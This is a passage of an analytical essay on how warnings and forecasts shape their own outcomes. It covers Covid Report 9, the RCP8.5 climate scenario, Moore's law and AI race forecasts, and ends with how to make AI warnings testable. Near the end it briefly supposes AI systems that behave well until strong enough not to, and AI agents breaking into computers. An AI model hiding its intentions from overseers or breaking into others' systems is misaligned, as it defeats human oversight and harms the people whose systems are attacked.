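Critics often compare the projected 510,000 deaths with the number of people who died. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* dates the projected deaths to mid-April 2020. But Report 9 projected that daily deaths would peak after about three months, and that intensive care beds could run out as early as the second week of April. A reader who relied on the wrong date would have concluded within a month that the forecast had failed.

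By March 2022, British death certificates had recorded more than 180,000 Covid deaths, and the United States had counted nearly a million. Both totals are less than half of the projections for doing nothing, but both countries acted, so the gap doesn't measure an error. The British total is well above the projections for suppression, but that comparison isn't a fair test either, because the government lifted and restored its restrictions on a different schedule from the model's, more infectious variants appeared, and vaccines arrived within a year.

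A fairer test is to rerun the model with better information. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh did this in the *BMJ* in October 2020. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well if it had assumed that each infected person infected about 3.5 others, above the 2.0 to 2.6 that Report 9 considered. On this evidence, Ferguson and colleagues underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Wouter Edeling and colleagues reported in 2021 that only 19 of the model's 940 inputs mattered much, but that the model could amplify uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300%. Report 9's projected death tolls were therefore less exact than they look.

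*Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* criticises the Imperial team for leaving the algorithm out of Report 9 and for taking key assumptions from another unreviewed paper that Ferguson co-authored. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released files in *CovidSim Report 9* that reproduce the original report's tables, and the files passed an outside code check. This rules out invented or miscopied numbers, but a reproducible forecast can still be wrong.

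Sweden came closer to testing what happens without a lockdown. In April 2020 a team that included researchers from Uppsala adapted the Imperial approach and projected about 96,000 deaths under the policies Sweden then had. Fewer than 6,000 Swedes had died by the end of July, and two years later the total was still less than a quarter of the projection. The projection assumed that Sweden would keep its policies, and it roughly did, so the miss counts heavily against the forecast. Ferguson did not make this forecast, but the error suggests that models of this kind gave too little weight to voluntary caution.

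American data support this explanation. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared visits to businesses on either side of local borders where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and Goolsbee and Syverson attributed only 7 of those points to the orders. People may have stayed at home partly because forecasts like Report 9 had frightened them, in which case the warnings could have saved lives without any law.

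### Was the lockdown right?

The Imperial team later estimated how many deaths the measures in 11 European countries had prevented, and *The coronavirus response* examines the assumptions behind both that estimate and Report 9. Such an estimate compares real deaths with those in a simulated epidemic where people behave as normal, so it counts lives that people saved by their own caution as saved by government measures. It also can't confirm the original warning, because both rely on similar assumptions about what would have happened without the measures.

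A narrower question is whether the government should have acted sooner, and two estimates indicate that it should have. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculates that the same measures a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 of the 45,130 deaths in England by 1 June 2020. Britain's public inquiry put the figure at about 23,000 in its November 2025 report, and thought that still earlier and milder steps might have avoided a full lockdown.

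Some of the measures look much worse than others. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* models 74 countries and finds effects ranging from 73% fewer deaths in Thailand to 7% more in the United Kingdom. The British result fits Report 9's finding that closing schools temporarily could backfire. Someone can therefore believe that Report 9 was broadly right about the danger, and that the government acted too late but should have kept schools open.

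### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate researchers published four greenhouse gas pathways for use in climate models. They named each after the extra heat it would trap by 2100, so RCP8.5 stands for 8.5 watts per square metre. RCP8.5 assumes a population of 12 billion, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. In this pathway, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry reach about 105 billion tonnes, nearly three times today's level.

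RCP8.5's designers presented it as a high-end case. But it was the only one of the four RCP scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve used it for comparison. Many began to call it "business as usual", and readers then took a high no-policy projection for the expected one.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They expected the policies of the time to cause about 3 °C of warming, compared with almost 5 °C under RCP8.5. They still considered 3 °C catastrophic, and worried that exaggerating the likely outcome would make people give up.

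Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They showed that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it remained the best match for planning up to 2050. Warming can also release carbon from thawing soils, which would push concentrations above what human emissions alone imply. Hausfather and Peters replied that the close match depended on estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. Fifteen years of agreement is weak evidence about coal use in 2100, just as early data could not confirm the collapse in *The Limits to Growth*.

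Projected warming has fallen from 5 °C to 3 °C since RCP8.5 came out, and campaigners would like to credit climate policy. A later set of scenarios without climate policy includes a "middle of the road" case with warming of about 4 °C, so roughly one degree of the drop comes from having started with an extreme baseline. Policy and cheaper technology account for the other degree. Even this may overstate their contribution if the middle case also assumes too much coal, as Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi's work on coal assumptions suggests.

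Dividing the credit for that second degree is harder. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cited an estimate that climate laws had lowered emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, about a tenth of the world's total. The cost of solar power fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, partly because Germany and other countries, responding to warnings about the climate, had subsidized panels when they were expensive. So the warnings did some good, but they can't be credited with preventing 5 °C of warming, because that much warming was never likely.

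### Is alarm about AI a new Covid panic?

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that "rushed regulation is bad regulation" and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI. He opposes both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law, which in his view treat AI as one technology. He sees it as a tool whose uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security need different rules. He points out that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who seldom agree, have both said that existing law already covers dangerous AI. But Khan also wrote that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside enforcement.

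Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* discusses the comparison with Covid at more length. He says governments used worst-case models to justify extreme measures, marginalised people who disagreed, seldom admitted mistakes and let emergency rules become lasting policy. He expects the same institutions to behave the same way over AI. His complaint is about the people who would respond to the forecast, so it would apply even if the forecast were correct.

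Others use Covid to argue the opposite. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian news report, reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely read warning about AI by asking readers to think back to February 2020. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) objected that Shumer couldn't explain how AI would cause harm beyond the loss of jobs.

People who call the response to Covid a panic may mean that others exaggerated the danger or that they chose bad measures. It is hard to argue that anyone exaggerated the danger of a disease that killed some 15 million people in two years. Some of the measures were bad, probably including British school closures, but that doesn't show that haste was the problem. If the British inquiry is right, the government resorted to a drastic measure because it had put off milder ones, which is an argument for passing modest AI laws early.

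A better argument for Lind's side is that the Covid models had stronger evidence behind them. By 16 March 2020, Covid had killed 6,470 people, and Ferguson and colleagues could fit their model to real deaths. Nobody has comparable data on AI extinction, so a person who distrusted the Covid models has even more reason to distrust an estimate of p(doom).

The analogy is also weaker for some AI measures than for others. A lockdown confines tens of millions of people, while California's SB 53 makes a few large companies publish safety plans and report incidents. An international treaty with inspections of computer chips would be much closer to what Bate fears. Governments sometimes give up emergency powers, as England did when it ended its last Covid restrictions in February 2022. But officials there could see infections and deaths falling relative to earlier waves. With AI, it may never be obvious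 that the danger has passed, and a treaty meant to be temporary could last for decades.

### Moore's law as a target

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry turned the trend into a schedule, publishing "roadmaps" of what each new generation of chips would require. A company can't make smaller circuits until other companies supply the right lenses, chemicals and machines, and the roadmaps gave them all the same date to work toward. Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it missed the date.

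Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping to the schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to pay for that research, so the forecast doesn't fully explain the progress. Despite the forecast, progress slowed as circuits approached the size of a few dozen atoms, and the industry dropped the roadmap in 2016.

### Does predicting an AI race start one?

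A forecast of an AI race could work in a similar way, since each side hurries when it expects the other to. There is good evidence that this happened at least once. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Altman later said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding.

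Evidence about governments is thinner. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the research institute DAIR, and argues that all three present AI's course as fixed and so narrow the choice of policies. It also cites a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries described AI as inevitable, and that promises and investments reinforced each other. Neither study shows that a government spent more because of a forecast. The paper's claim about inevitability also fits the MIRI and DAIR texts badly, since by its own account MIRI wants an international halt or strict limits, and DAIR thinks people can refuse harmful systems.

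The model of racing and pausing by Roussel and colleagues shows when a forecast could change a country's decision. If a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning is good (C = 5), a country should race only if it thinks its rival has more than about a 79% chance of racing. A president who thinks China is 70% likely to race would therefore pause, but he would race if an adviser persuaded him that the chance was 90%. If China's leaders notice and reason in the same way, they race too. In the model, such forecasts affect only leaders with a moderate fear of catastrophe.

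Companies also have reasons to race that are unrelated to warnings. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google because it threatened Google's business. A forecast of a race may also be accurate. The best way to correct a false forecast is with information about the rival. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. The United States kept building missiles, so the correction either came too late or had too little effect.

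### How to make a warning checkable

A forecaster can allow for people acting on a warning by stating the risk both with and without a named measure. Report 9 did this, so Rice and colleagues could test its assumptions afterwards. The measure has to be specific, such as "if companies admit outside evaluators by June", because a vague condition like "if governments act responsibly" lets the forecaster claim success whatever happens.

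People can also check intermediate predictions. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving Philip Tetlock that tries to address part of this problem by having AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

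Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% yearly chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and another gives 1%. Five years without such an accident would favour the second forecaster by only 1.6 to 1, but an accident in the first year would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1. So quiet years should change people's minds slowly. Sceptics' predictions can be tested in the same way. Alexander complains in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that, with each new generation of language models, Pinker has seemed to doubt that they would become more intelligent.

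Small accidents are a poor guide to large ones if AI systems behave well until they are strong enough not to, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Safety work can also prevent the small accidents, so their absence doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting what models will do in closed experiments with safeguards switched off, where researchers can observe dangerous behaviour without letting it do harm.

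Comparing places that acted differently can show whether a measure was needed. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the new year. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests the Americans overspent. However, those countries may have relied less on old computers, and they could use software that American suppliers had already corrected.

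Researchers cannot test a warning of human extinction by comparing countries with and without AI safety rules, because an AI built in a country without them could kill people everywhere. They can still compare lesser harms, such as how often each company's AI agents break into other people's computers before and after the company adopts a safeguard. That would require companies to adopt the safeguard at different times and report break-ins in the same way.
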